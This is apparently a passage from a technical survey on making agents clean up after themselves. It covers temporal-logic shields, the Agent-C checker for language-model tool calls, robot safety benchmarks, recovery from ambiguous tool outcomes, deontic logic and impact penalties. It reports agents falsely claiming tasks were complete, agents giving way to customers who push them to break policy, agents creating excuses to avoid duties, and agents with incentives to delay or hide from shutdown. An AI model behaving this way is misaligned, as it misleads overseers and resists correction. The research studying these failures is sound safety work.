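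*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) presents a method for learning a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. During training, a separate mechanism keeps the agent away from actions predicted to be unsafe. The designer should include the parcel in the formula, or the agent could satisfy it vacuously by never opening the door.

A shield based on a worst-case game, by contrast, treats the environment as the agent's opponent. If the model allows the latch to fail, the environment can make it fail every time. No deadline is then safe, so the shield never lets the agent open a door that it would have to close by a deadline. With GR(1), the designer can add the assumption that the latch eventually catches if the agent keeps trying. The agent can then satisfy the response rule, but it still cannot guarantee that it will meet a deadline, because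 the assumption doesn't limit the number of tries.

Under the scheme of charges and refunds, the agent decides separately whether to make each try at closing the door. Each try reduces its reward by 0.1, and if the latch catches, the agent recovers the charge of 1. When the latch catches 80% of the time, the agent needs 1.25 tries on average and keeps trying until it succeeds. If wear reduces that probability to below 10%, another try loses more reward than it recovers on average, and an agent that has learned this will leave the door open.

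## Checking the tool calls and robot actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses its actions by writing text. Its developer gives the model a list of tools, which are programs for tasks such as looking up an order or opening a file. When the model writes a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The tool calls form a trace, so a designer can apply the same rules to them as to a planner's actions.

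The easiest way to give such an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt, but the agent may not follow it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, ran a test in a simulated shop that allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had the policy in its prompt but still tried to issue the refund.

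### A solver between the model and its tools

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a program that checks every tool call before it runs. One of their example rules is a clean-up obligation:

After(open(file = f₁), True, close(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂).

The first part names the call that triggers the rule, and the second can limit the rule to certain calls ("True" means it always applies). The third part names the call that must follow, and the last requires both calls to concern the same file. Agent-C translates the rule into a formula in first-order logic, which requires that for every time t at which the agent calls "open", there is a later time t′ at which it calls "close" on the same file. This is the response pattern with a condition that tracks each file separately, as in the example with several doors.

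The rule refers to calls, whereas the closed-door rules referred to the door's state. If the agent calls "close" and the tool returns an error, the agent has still met the obligation, because an After rule cannot mention the output of the later call. If a colleague closes the file, the agent has not met the obligation. An agent that opens the same file twice needs only one "close".

Agent-C checks a call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. Given the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call, the solver determines whether any complete trace could begin with these calls and satisfy the rules. If none could, the calls form a bad prefix and Agent-C rejects the proposed call. The next table applies the rule to the agent that fetches a parcel, with "door" in place of "file".

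| Calls so far | Next step | Can the whole trace still keep the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | yes, if "close" follows later | The call runs. |
| open | move | yes, if "close" follows later | The call runs. |
| open, move, pick, move, drop | end the run | no | The run ends with an error. |
| open, move, pick, move, drop | close | yes | The call runs. |
| open, move, pick, move, drop, close | end the run | yes | The run ends safely. |

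With this rule alone, Agent-C never rejects a call, because the agent could always close the door later. Agent-C treats the run as over when the model writes ordinary text instead of a tool call, and only the check it makes then can detect a breach. If the trace satisfies the rules, Agent-C marks the ending as safe and passes the text to the user. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending satisfies the rules.

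If a run ends with an obligation outstanding, Agent-C marks the run as an error and withholds the text, but it does not send the model back to meet the obligation, for example by closing a door. The monitor that Yang and colleagues built for robots in 2023 prevented the robot from stopping too early. A designer could change Agent-C to do the same, since it already gives the model an error message when the model repeatedly fails to produce an acceptable call.

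The solver also has no information about doors beyond the rules, so it would let the agent from the earlier example drop its key down the drain. The designer can prevent this by adding a rule that "close" may never follow dropping the key. Agent-C then rejects dropping the key while the agent still has to close a door, and rejects "open" once the key is gone.

When Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to produce another. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, using a list of probabilities to choose each one. With open-weight models, Agent-C has access to these probabilities, so it can delete the rejected call and have the model continue from just before it. Companies that host closed models do not release all the probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. The small open model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of simulated shop tasks with the first method and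 36.5% with the second.

### What the customer-service tests measured

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline, in which a second language model plays the customer. They compared Agent-C with two other safeguards: AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules to the agent's actions, and DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge whether a call violates the policy. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

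| Model | Safeguard | Shop: followed policy | Shop: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
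| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |

The perfect compliance follows from the proof, as long as the formal rules capture the policy. The completion rates are more informative, because a safeguard can achieve perfect compliance by rejecting everything. Agent-C raised completion for all three models, although AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, since an agent without a safeguard gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

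The team also wrote 17 shop tasks and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the policy, for instance by asking it to cancel someone else's order. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the intended harm in 29.4% of the shop tasks and 11.8% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

The benchmark rules printed in the paper either require one call before another, such as identifying the customer before looking up an order, or forbid a call in certain circumstances. Agent-C can enforce these rules by rejecting a call, but for a clean-up obligation it relies on the check at the end. The 100% result therefore does not measure how often an agent would close what it had opened.

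### From English to formulas

Someone still has to write the rules in logic. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used a language model to translate English rules into LTL, and newer models can produce whole rule sets. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, its list of tools and a worked example for cancelling an order. When Agent-C enforced the resulting rules on Qwen3-8B, the model followed the policy in every shop task and completed 42.1% of them, the same as with hand-written rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks.

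An equal score on one benchmark does not prove that two sets of rules mean the same thing. Zhan and colleagues tested for equivalent meaning directly in SENTINEL, their evaluation of simulated household robots. They gave each model English safety rules, a list of the objects in the room and the propositions it could use. A program then converted the model's formula and the correct one into automata and checked whether they accept exactly the same traces. The next table gives the share of formulas that passed this check.

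| Model | State invariants | Ordering constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1% | 8.2% |

Clean-up rules are ordering constraints, which the larger models translated almost perfectly. They had more trouble with prohibitions that apply only under some condition, such as keeping paper away from a stove that is on. Over both types of rule together, the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 71.4% and 76.4% right, compared with 82.1% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

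The English version of the clean-up rule was easy to translate because its wording, that if an appliance is on, it must eventually be turned off, matches G(on → F off) almost word for word. A request to leave the kitchen as the robot found it would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out which facts matter and what state they should return to.

### Where household robots fail

A robot can interpret a rule correctly and still break it, so Zhan and colleagues tested plans and their execution separately. They tested the plans in the simulator VirtualHome. Each model wrote a list of intermediate states, such as "the pan is on the stove", and a search program looked for actions to connect them. SENTINEL then checked the resulting plan against the LTL rules.

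SENTINEL tested execution in AI2-THOR, a simulator that models distances and collisions. The models turned their plans into detailed actions, and each model attempted every task five times. SENTINEL merged the attempts into a tree that branches wherever they diverge. It then used computation tree logic, which adds "on all paths" and "on some path" to the temporal operators, to require that the safety rules hold on every branch. Merging cut the time to check 100 attempts from 18 seconds to 0.8, because a beginning shared by several attempts needs only one check.

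| Model | Safe plans | Safe plans that reach the goal | Safe runs | Safe runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 86.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The table shows that a good planning score is weak evidence of safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote safe plans about equally often, but Opus 4.7 had twice as many safe runs. The difference between the two halves of the table does not measure how many safe plans became unsafe in execution, because the halves come from different simulators with different tasks and rules.

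GPT-5 was safe in 86.4% of runs on short tasks but 10.3% on long ones. Many failures involved physical details missing from the plan. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle across a bathroom without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one attempt, the program that steers the robot took the shortest route, which led past a towel.

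Zhan and colleagues then added a simple shield that puts the candle out when the robot sees something flammable nearby. It made some runs safe but failed in most of the candle tasks, often because the towel was outside the robot's field of view. The shield also has a side effect, because the robot found the candle lit and leaves it unlit.

Including the rules in the prompt helped more with planning than with execution. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote safe plans 83.4% of the time without any rules, 94.2% with English rules and 96.5% with LTL rules. In execution, LTL rules raised the share of safe runs for all four models tested, but lowered the share of runs that were both safe and successful for three of them. For Claude Sonnet 4, that share fell from 19.6% to 11.1%.

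When SENTINEL found a violation, it returned the offending part of the run to Claude Opus 4.7, which could revise its actions up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points. When another copy of the same model judged the runs instead, the share rose by only 5.2 points. In nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, that judge either missed the problem or misidentified it.

These plan and run figures all combine clean-up rules with other rules, so we cannot tell from them how often a robot left the stove on. The failures Zhan and colleagues describe in detail involve prohibitions, such as the rule to keep a phone away from water. Zhan and colleagues also mention that models sometimes translated an ordering constraint correctly and then wrote a plan that violated it.

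In one of their sample tasks, the safety rules can conflict with the goal. The robot has to cook some food, and the goal requires the oven to be on at the end. The safety rules require an oven that is on to be off eventually. If the trace ends when the robot reaches the goal, no plan can satisfy both. Weld and Etzioni's restore rule avoided this conflict by making an exception for changes that the goal entails.

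### Actions without an exact inverse

Many tool calls have no exact inverse. A robot can switch off a stove, but an agent that has sent an email can at best send a correction. Database researchers dealt with a similar problem in 1987 by introducing the saga, which splits a long transaction into smaller steps with compensating actions. If the transaction fails partway, the system runs these actions to make up for the steps already completed.

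In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasize that a compensating action is a new action, which may need its own permission and may fail. It also may not reverse every consequence. Deleting a draft can restore a folder to its earlier state, but deleting the record of a message does not retract it once someone has received it.

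A clean-up rule for such an agent therefore has to specify what counts as undoing the change. Suppose the agent charges a customer by mistake. A refund restores the customer's balance but leaves two entries on the bank statement. The agent can satisfy a rule that the balance must return to its earlier value, but not one that the statement must look the same as before. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues examine the full history of effects as well as the final state, which can look correct even if the agent did something irreversible along the way.

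The order of compensation can matter too. If the agent creates a customer record and then an invoice that refers to it, deleting the record first would leave the invoice without a customer. Zhu and colleagues forbid the agent from undoing a step while another step that depends on it is in effect or might still take effect.

### When a call times out

An agent also has to know whether its cleanup worked. Suppose it tries to close the door by sending a request to a building-control service and gets no reply before the time limit. The request may have failed, it may have closed the door, or it may still be in transit. Until the agent learns more, it can't tell whether it has met its obligation to close the door.

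If the request was "close the door", the agent can safely repeat it, because closing a closed door changes nothing. Programmers call such a request idempotent. If the request was to press the button of the garage door from the earlier example, a second press might reopen the door. Checking the door first may not prevent this, because the agent might see an open door and press again to close it, after which the delayed first press arrives and reopens it.

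Some services reduce the uncertainty. They may accept an idempotency key, which is a label sent with each request, and ignore any repeat with the same key until it expires. They may also guarantee that a request takes effect within a fixed time or not at all. Zhu and colleagues studied how an agent should proceed when it knows which of these guarantees a service offers.

Their system keeps a list of all states compatible with what the agent has observed. The agent can query the service, send a request, wait, compensate for an earlier step or hand the task to a person. A shield rejects any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one of the listed states. After each observation, the system removes the states that are no longer compatible. It certifies a task as complete only if every remaining state satisfies the goal and would still satisfy it as delayed requests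 arrive. In the garage door example, the system can't certify the task while another press may still be on its way, even if the door is closed.

In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios with a total of 37 possible hidden situations and compared five ways of choosing actions. A planner that looked up to six decisions ahead certified 28 of the 37 as complete. Three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules, also certified 28. An agent that stopped immediately certified 2. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for the fixed rules, but needed 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

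An earlier version of the planner certified only 27. In the case it missed, the agent had to remove an old configuration and then activate a new one, but it kept waiting before it began the removal and ran out of time. The agents also reached the goal in two cases that the system could not certify. In one, the request had worked, but the service offered no way to check. In the other, the request took effect only after the agent's permission had expired.

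The second experiment used two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 of the hidden situations. Both models received the task and the available evidence, and the same shield checked their actions. In half of the runs, they also received the planner's recommended next action.

| Result in 58 runs per condition | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified as complete | 9 | 30 |
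| Goal actually reached | 15 | 33 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals rejected | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

In each condition, four of the certified runs were already complete at the start. Without advice, the models therefore completed only five tasks by acting, and most of their proposals were unsafe. Without the shield, such an agent could easily have made things worse while trying to repair them. The false claims are a particular problem for clean-up rules, because a designer cannot rely on the agent's report that it has put everything back.

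The advice clearly helped, but fixed rules might have supplied it as well as the planner did. The rules did equally well in the first experiment, and Zhu and colleagues did not test them as a source of advice. The planner was also given a list of every response the simulated services might give, including responses to later attempts. Real services rarely come with such a list, and the guarantees no longer hold if the list omits what actually happened.

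Most of the scenarios concern finishing a task without repeating steps, and only a few require the agent to remove something. In one group of four paired runs about replacing a configuration, the models completed none without advice and one with it. These runs are the most direct evidence here on undoing a change, but they are too few to estimate how reliably language-model agents can do so.

Sometimes the available evidence cannot show whether the agent has cleaned up. The agent can then hand the task to a person, as it did in four of the runs with advice. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the known effects, the open questions, the remaining obligations and the actions still permitted.

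## Where the duty comes from, when it lapses and what follows a breach

Suppose an agent finds that the latch is broken, tells a colleague that the door is still open, and declares itself done. Another agent with the same broken latch declares itself done without telling anyone. Both break the finish rule. A trace either satisfies a temporal formula or violates it, so the formula cannot express that the first agent behaved better.

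Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express this because it separates what is true from what ought to be true. In the standard version, each possible state of the world has a set of ideal alternatives. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all of them, permissible if it is true in at least one, and impermissible if it is true in none. "The door ought to be closed" can therefore be true while the door is open.

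### How opening a door creates a duty

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that unlocks a door and then has a duty to lock it again. The situation calculus is a logic for describing actions and their effects. A situation is the sequence of actions so far, S₀ is the empty sequence, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s.

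Kalala and colleagues use a relation O(s′, s), which means that s′ is accessible from s. The accessible situations serve as the ideal alternatives:

Oblg(φ, s) means that φ is true in every s′ for which O(s′, s) holds.

A locked door is obligatory in situation s if it is locked in every situation accessible from s, whether or not it is locked in s. The remaining task is to specify how each action changes the set of accessible situations.

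An ordinary action, such as walking to the door, is added to each accessible situation. Walking does not affect the lock, so a door that was locked in all of these situations remains locked. Unlocking the door is an obligation-producing action, which here creates a duty to lock it again. The situations accessible afterwards are those the agent could reach from the old ones by some action that leaves the door locked. The door is therefore locked in all of them, although the agent has just unlocked the real door. A third kind of action ends a duty by making the required fact true. In the example, locking the door ends one duty and creates another, to notify the manager.

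| Action | Door afterwards | What the agent owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| walk to the door | locked | nothing |
| unlock | unlocked | a locked door |
| lock | locked | a notice to the manager |
| notify | locked | nothing |

Kalala and colleagues state the intended behaviour of duties as a theorem with three parts. An obligation-producing action creates its duty, the duty ends when an action makes the required fact true, and until then the duty persists through every other action. Because duties persist in this way, as ordinary facts do under the frame assumption, the designer does not have to list all the duties that an action such as walking leaves unchanged.

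To find out whether a duty holds after a sequence of actions, the agent can apply regression to one action at a time, from last to first, until only a question about S₀ remains. In the paper's example, the agent unlocks the door at time 10 and presses its button at time 20. The first step removes the button press. The second removes the unlocking, and the remaining question is whether some action would leave the door locked in the situations accessible from S₀. Locking it would, so the duty holds.

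In 2004, Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig ranked alternative situations by how ideal they were, and treated something as obligatory if it was true in all the most ideal ones. Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking, so a situation is either accessible or not. This simplifies the definition, but an agent that has already breached a duty needs a ranking to choose between imperfect options. Kalala and colleagues leave breaches to future work.

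Kalala and colleagues' axiom for O also fails when an action changes the required fact itself. When the agent locks the door and this creates no further duty, the axiom admits only situations in which the door is unlocked immediately after the agent has locked it. No such situation exists, and when no situation is accessible, every statement counts as obligatory, including "the door is locked", so the duty has not ended. The paper's proof that duties end assumes that at least one situation is accessible, and the paper omits the proofs of the other two parts. The regression example makes a related error by treating the button as having no effect on the lock, although under the paper's own axioms, pressing it unlocks the door. The paper reports no implementation or experiments, which might have exposed these errors.

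For a single door, an ordinary fluent is enough:

owed(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock ∨ (owed(s) ∧ ¬locked(do(a, s))).

The agent is obliged to lock the door if it has just unlocked it, or if it was already obliged to lock it and the door is still unlocked. This axiom, which is not in the paper, has all three properties and works much like "outstanding" in the reference-state construction. The accessibility relation is meant to let the agent derive new obligations from old ones, which this axiom does not do.

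### Chisholm's puzzle

Suppose the agent has to close the door within four steps, but the latch jams and the agent misses the deadline. Nothing it does afterwards can satisfy the rule, so the rule gives it no reason to choose between closing the door late, reporting the problem and doing nothing.

The agent needs a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when it has not met another obligation. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about such obligations. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, give it as follows: you ought to help your neighbour; if you help, you should tell them; if you don't help, you shouldn't tell them; and you don't help. The same puzzle arises with the door:

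1. The agent ought to close the door.
2. If it closes the door, it ought not to report an open door.
3. If it does not close the door, it ought to report an open door.
4. It does not close the door.

These statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, but standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. If the designer writes the second as Ought(close → ¬report) and the third as ¬close → Ought(report), the first two statements imply that the agent ought not to report, and the last two imply that it ought to. These conclusions contradict each other because the logic requires at least one ideal alternative.

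The designer could rewrite the third statement as Ought(¬close → report). This removes the contradiction, but the third statement now follows from the first, because the agent closes the door in every ideal alternative. Worse, the first two statements still imply that the agent ought not to report. If the designer instead rewrites the second statement as close → Ought(¬report), that statement follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

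Claßen and Delgrande avoid the problem by ranking courses of action. Their method first looks for behaviour that follows all the rules. It then sets aside every rule except those whose condition could never arise if the agent followed them all. Here only the third rule remains, because an agent that follows every rule never leaves the door open. Behaviour that follows all three rules has rank 0, other behaviour that follows the third has rank 1, and the rest has rank 2. Leaving aside the timing of the actions, the result for the door is:

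| What the agent does | Rank |
|---|---|
| closes the door and does not report it | 0 |
| closes the door but reports it as open | 1 |
| leaves the door open and reports it | 1 |
| leaves the door open and does not report it | 2 |

If the latch is broken, only the last two options are available, and the agent should report the door. But the method ranks a false report the same as leaving the door open and reporting it. The original puzzle has a similar tie, where helping without telling the neighbour ranks the same as doing neither. A designer who wants to rank the tied options differently has to add that distinction herself.

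Claßen and Delgrande also show how to turn the ranking into an ordinary fluent, a number that starts at 0 and rises with each bad action. A planner then only has to minimize that number, without any special deontic reasoning. The number never falls, so later good behaviour does not cancel an earlier breach. In the most general version, a rule can refer to what the agent intends to do within the next k steps, so the designer could require the agent to report now if it does not intend to close the door in that time.

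### Rules that apply after a breach

Temporal logic can also express duties that follow a breach, if one rule can refer to the status of another. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* classifies a rule as satisfied or violated, either for now or permanently. A compensation rule requires a second rule to hold if the first is permanently violated.

The simplest form of a compensation rule lets the agent send a report before it opens the door and count that report as compensation for leaving the door open later. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) discusses the same problem using the example of a customer who must pay a supplement for cancelling a closed order. Early payment may be acceptable in that case, but a designer who wants to rule out early compensation can require it to come after the violation.

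The agent must also learn of the breach while it can still respond. The response rule has no deadline, so failing to close the door becomes a permanent violation only when the run is over, which is too late for the agent to report it. A deadline solves this, and a monitor that checks several rules together can too. In a ticket-booking example from the paper on metaconstraints, a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, but nobody may both cancel and get a ticket. When a customer pays and then cancels, neither rule is permanently violated on its own, but the joint monitor detects at once that no continuation can satisfy both. If the designer adds a rule that the door never closes after the latch breaks, a joint monitor can detect the breach as soon as the latch breaks, and the agent can report it immediately.

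A further weakness of a compensation rule is that an agent can satisfy it either by closing the door on time or by leaving it open and reporting it. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) describes a legal view in which a breach followed by compensation is still lawful but less ideal than no breach. A single temporal formula cannot express "less ideal", so an agent that finds reporting easier than closing may never close the door.

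Penalties can restore the difference. Suppose each action carries a penalty of 1, an open door at the end adds 10, and failing to report it adds another 5. The total is 1 for closing the door, 11 for reporting it and 15 for doing neither, so the agent closes the door if it can and otherwise reports it. The penalty of 10 must depend on the door itself and not on the agent's report, or the agent would get a lower penalty by not reporting.

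### Agents that check themselves

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) gives each rule a temporal condition, a repair action for when the condition fails and, optionally, an improvement action for when it succeeds. The agent checks its rules while it runs, at intervals the designer chooses. Costantini added these rules to DALI, a logic-programming language for agents, and implemented a prototype.

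Her main example is an agent in charge of a bank's cash machine. A customer who enters the room should leave within five minutes. The agent checks every 30 seconds and alerts a human operator if the customer is still inside after the deadline. For the door, the condition would be that it is closed by the deadline, and the repair would be to alert somebody.

The cash-machine agent also expects the machine to hold more than a minimum amount for eight hours after each refill, however many customers withdraw money. If the amount falls too low, the agent refills the machine and reconsiders the standard refill amount. A robbery is a "breaking event", which lifts the rule, and the agent responds by calling the police.

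This lets the agent respond differently to a failure and to an event that excuses it. But the repair can fail, just as a compensating tool call can, and the agent can miss a violation until the next check. Costantini describes how the rules work but does not measure how often the repairs succeed.

### When the door must stay open

During a fire alarm, the agent may have to leave the door open. It can still follow the finish rule by waiting until the alarm stops, closing the door and then declaring itself done. But if it has a deadline of four steps to close the door, it cannot both meet that deadline and leave the door open throughout a long alarm.

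The designer can write the exception into the rule:

G(iOpen → F≤4 (closed ∨ alarm)).

An ordinary monitor can check this formula, but the formula excuses more than she probably intended. If the alarm sounds in even one state before the deadline, the agent never has to close the door, even after the alarm stops. She needs another rule to restore the duty, giving the agent four steps from the end of the alarm. A breaking event in Costantini's system raises the same issue, because it lifts the rule from then on.

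Alternatively, she can keep both rules unchanged and rank the alarm rule higher. The agent then leaves the door open and breaks the deadline rule, and the monitor records the breach. This record can trigger a report or a late closing, whereas with an exception there is no breach to respond to. One ranking also settles conflicts nobody foresaw. With ten rules, 45 pairs might conflict, and writing an exception for each would be tedious. But a fixed ranking puts the alarm rule first even during a drill in which the door should be closed.

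*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses arguments to decide whether a rule applies. The rules come from several parties, including the user, the manufacturer and the law. One argument can defeat a rule, and another can defeat that argument and reinstate the rule. In the door example, "the alarm is sounding" would defeat the duty to close the door, and "this is a drill" would restore it. Someone has to supply these arguments, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

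### Agents that create their own excuse

An exception gives the agent a reason to bring about the excusing condition. If the agent can set off the fire alarm, it can avoid having to close the door. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly so that they could go out for walks. In one version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so a learning agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

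To discourage this, Alcaraz has the agent learn separate estimates of how each action affects its reward, its compliance and the chance that an exception will arise. The agent is responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. In the simplest method, the agent chooses actions in a strict order of priority:

1. Minimize violations of rules that apply.
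2. Minimize non-compliance with rules whose exceptions it is responsible for.
3. Maximize reward.

An agent that sets off the alarm to avoid closing the door does badly on the second criterion. Because the estimates take future steps into account, the agent has a reason not to set off the alarm.

This method still lets the agent exploit an alarm that somebody else has set off. Even if the agent could deliver the parcel without leaving any door open, it might choose a route on which the alarm excuses an open door. Alcaraz's second method therefore also makes the agent prefer the most compliant way of reaching a goal. A third method covers agents that have a legitimate reason to trigger an exception. For example, a robot whose tasks include testing the alarm would not be held responsible for the exception that the test creates.

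The test of responsibility is broad. A kitchen robot that makes toast slightly raises the chance of a fire alarm, so it would count as responsible even if none of its goals involved the door. The third method would excuse the robot only if making toast was one of its goals.

### When a colleague closes the door

Whether a colleague can fulfil the agent's duty depends on what the duty requires. Deontic logicians distinguish what ought to be ("the door ought to be closed") from what somebody ought to do ("the agent ought to close the door"). If the duty concerns the state of the door, it ends when the colleague closes it. If it concerns the agent's action, the agent must still close the door, which it can't do without first reopening it. The first version is better for cleaning up.

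Kalala and colleagues describe the duty as one that the agent must meet through its own action, but in their theorem the duty ends as soon as the door is locked, no matter who locks it. Their logic also cannot distinguish the agent locking the door from someone else locking it, because it does not represent who performs an action.

### When somebody switches the agent off

If somebody switches the agent off while the door is open, the run ends with a duty outstanding. The monitors in the paper on metaconstraints count a rule as broken if it is still violated when the run ends, even if the agent was on its way to the door. This describes the door correctly but can be a bad basis for rewards, because a learning agent that loses reward whenever somebody switches it off with the door open has a reason to delay the switch-off. If the designer waives the penalty, an agent that can bring about its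 own switch-off can escape the duty, which is norm avoidance again. The designer could waive the penalty only when the agent is not responsible for the switch-off, using a test like Alcaraz's.

None of these choices gets the door closed. The agents in Costantini's system check their own rules, so switching one off also stops the checks and the repairs. A separate monitor can keep running and pass the outstanding obligation to a person or to the next agent. Otherwise, the next agent finds the door already open when it starts, and the finish rule doesn't require it to close the door.

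## Clean-up rules compared with penalties on impact

Every rule so far mentions the door because a designer thought to include it. AI safety researchers have also looked for ways to discourage side effects without having to list them. One is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world, or how much it changes what anyone can still do there.

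Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such a penalty as two separate choices, a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the present state s deviates from it. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines.

| Baseline | Meaning |
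|---|---|
| Starting state | the state in which the agent began |
| Inaction | the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

In the two-room example, only the agent changes anything, so the first two baselines are the same.

### Four measures

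The simplest measure of distance counts the facts that differ from the baseline, as the fluent-preserving planners did. Krakovna and her colleagues instead consider which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = gᴺ,

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and g is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent cannot get to y at all, R is 0. With g = 1, the undiscounted case, R records only whether y is within reach.

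An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the unreachability of the baseline. It has its maximum value after any irreversible change, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the losses over the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

A broken vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and a second broken vase removes more states.

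Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward the agent could earn under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty for an action is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. Random auxiliary functions work surprisingly well, and in one small test five were enough.

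This penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off keeps its ability to earn every kind of reward, so a measure that counted only losses would not discourage it from hiding.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. When the agent finishes, it receives a bonus of

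β Σᵢ F(i) gᴺⁱ⁽ˢ⁾,

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to that task's goal. They treat every state as an equally likely goal. In a second version, they replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), so the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been under inaction. If every action has a certain outcome, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

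### The penalty for an open door

Suppose the agent has delivered the parcel to A and left the door open, but could close it in one step. Without discounting, the closed-door state is still fully reachable, so the penalty for leaving the door open is zero. With a discount factor of g, the reachability of that state falls from 1 to g, a loss of only 1 − g, or 0.01 if g is 0.99.

Even this small loss doesn't make the agent close the door, because the open door brings other states closer. Of the 12 states in the example, 10 are one step closer when the door is open and 2 are one step further away. The next table compares the penalties for the two possible endings, with the starting state as the baseline.

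| Measure | Door left open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed facts outside the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Unreachability, g = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachability, g = 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Relative reachability, g = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, g = 0.99 | 0.0082 | 0.0114 |

Only the count of changed facts gives the agent a reason to close the door, while both discounted measures favour leaving it open. To return to the starting state, the agent would have to carry the parcel back to B, first reopening the door if it had closed it. With β = 1 and no baseline, the future-task bonus is also higher with the door open (0.977) than with it closed (0.970).

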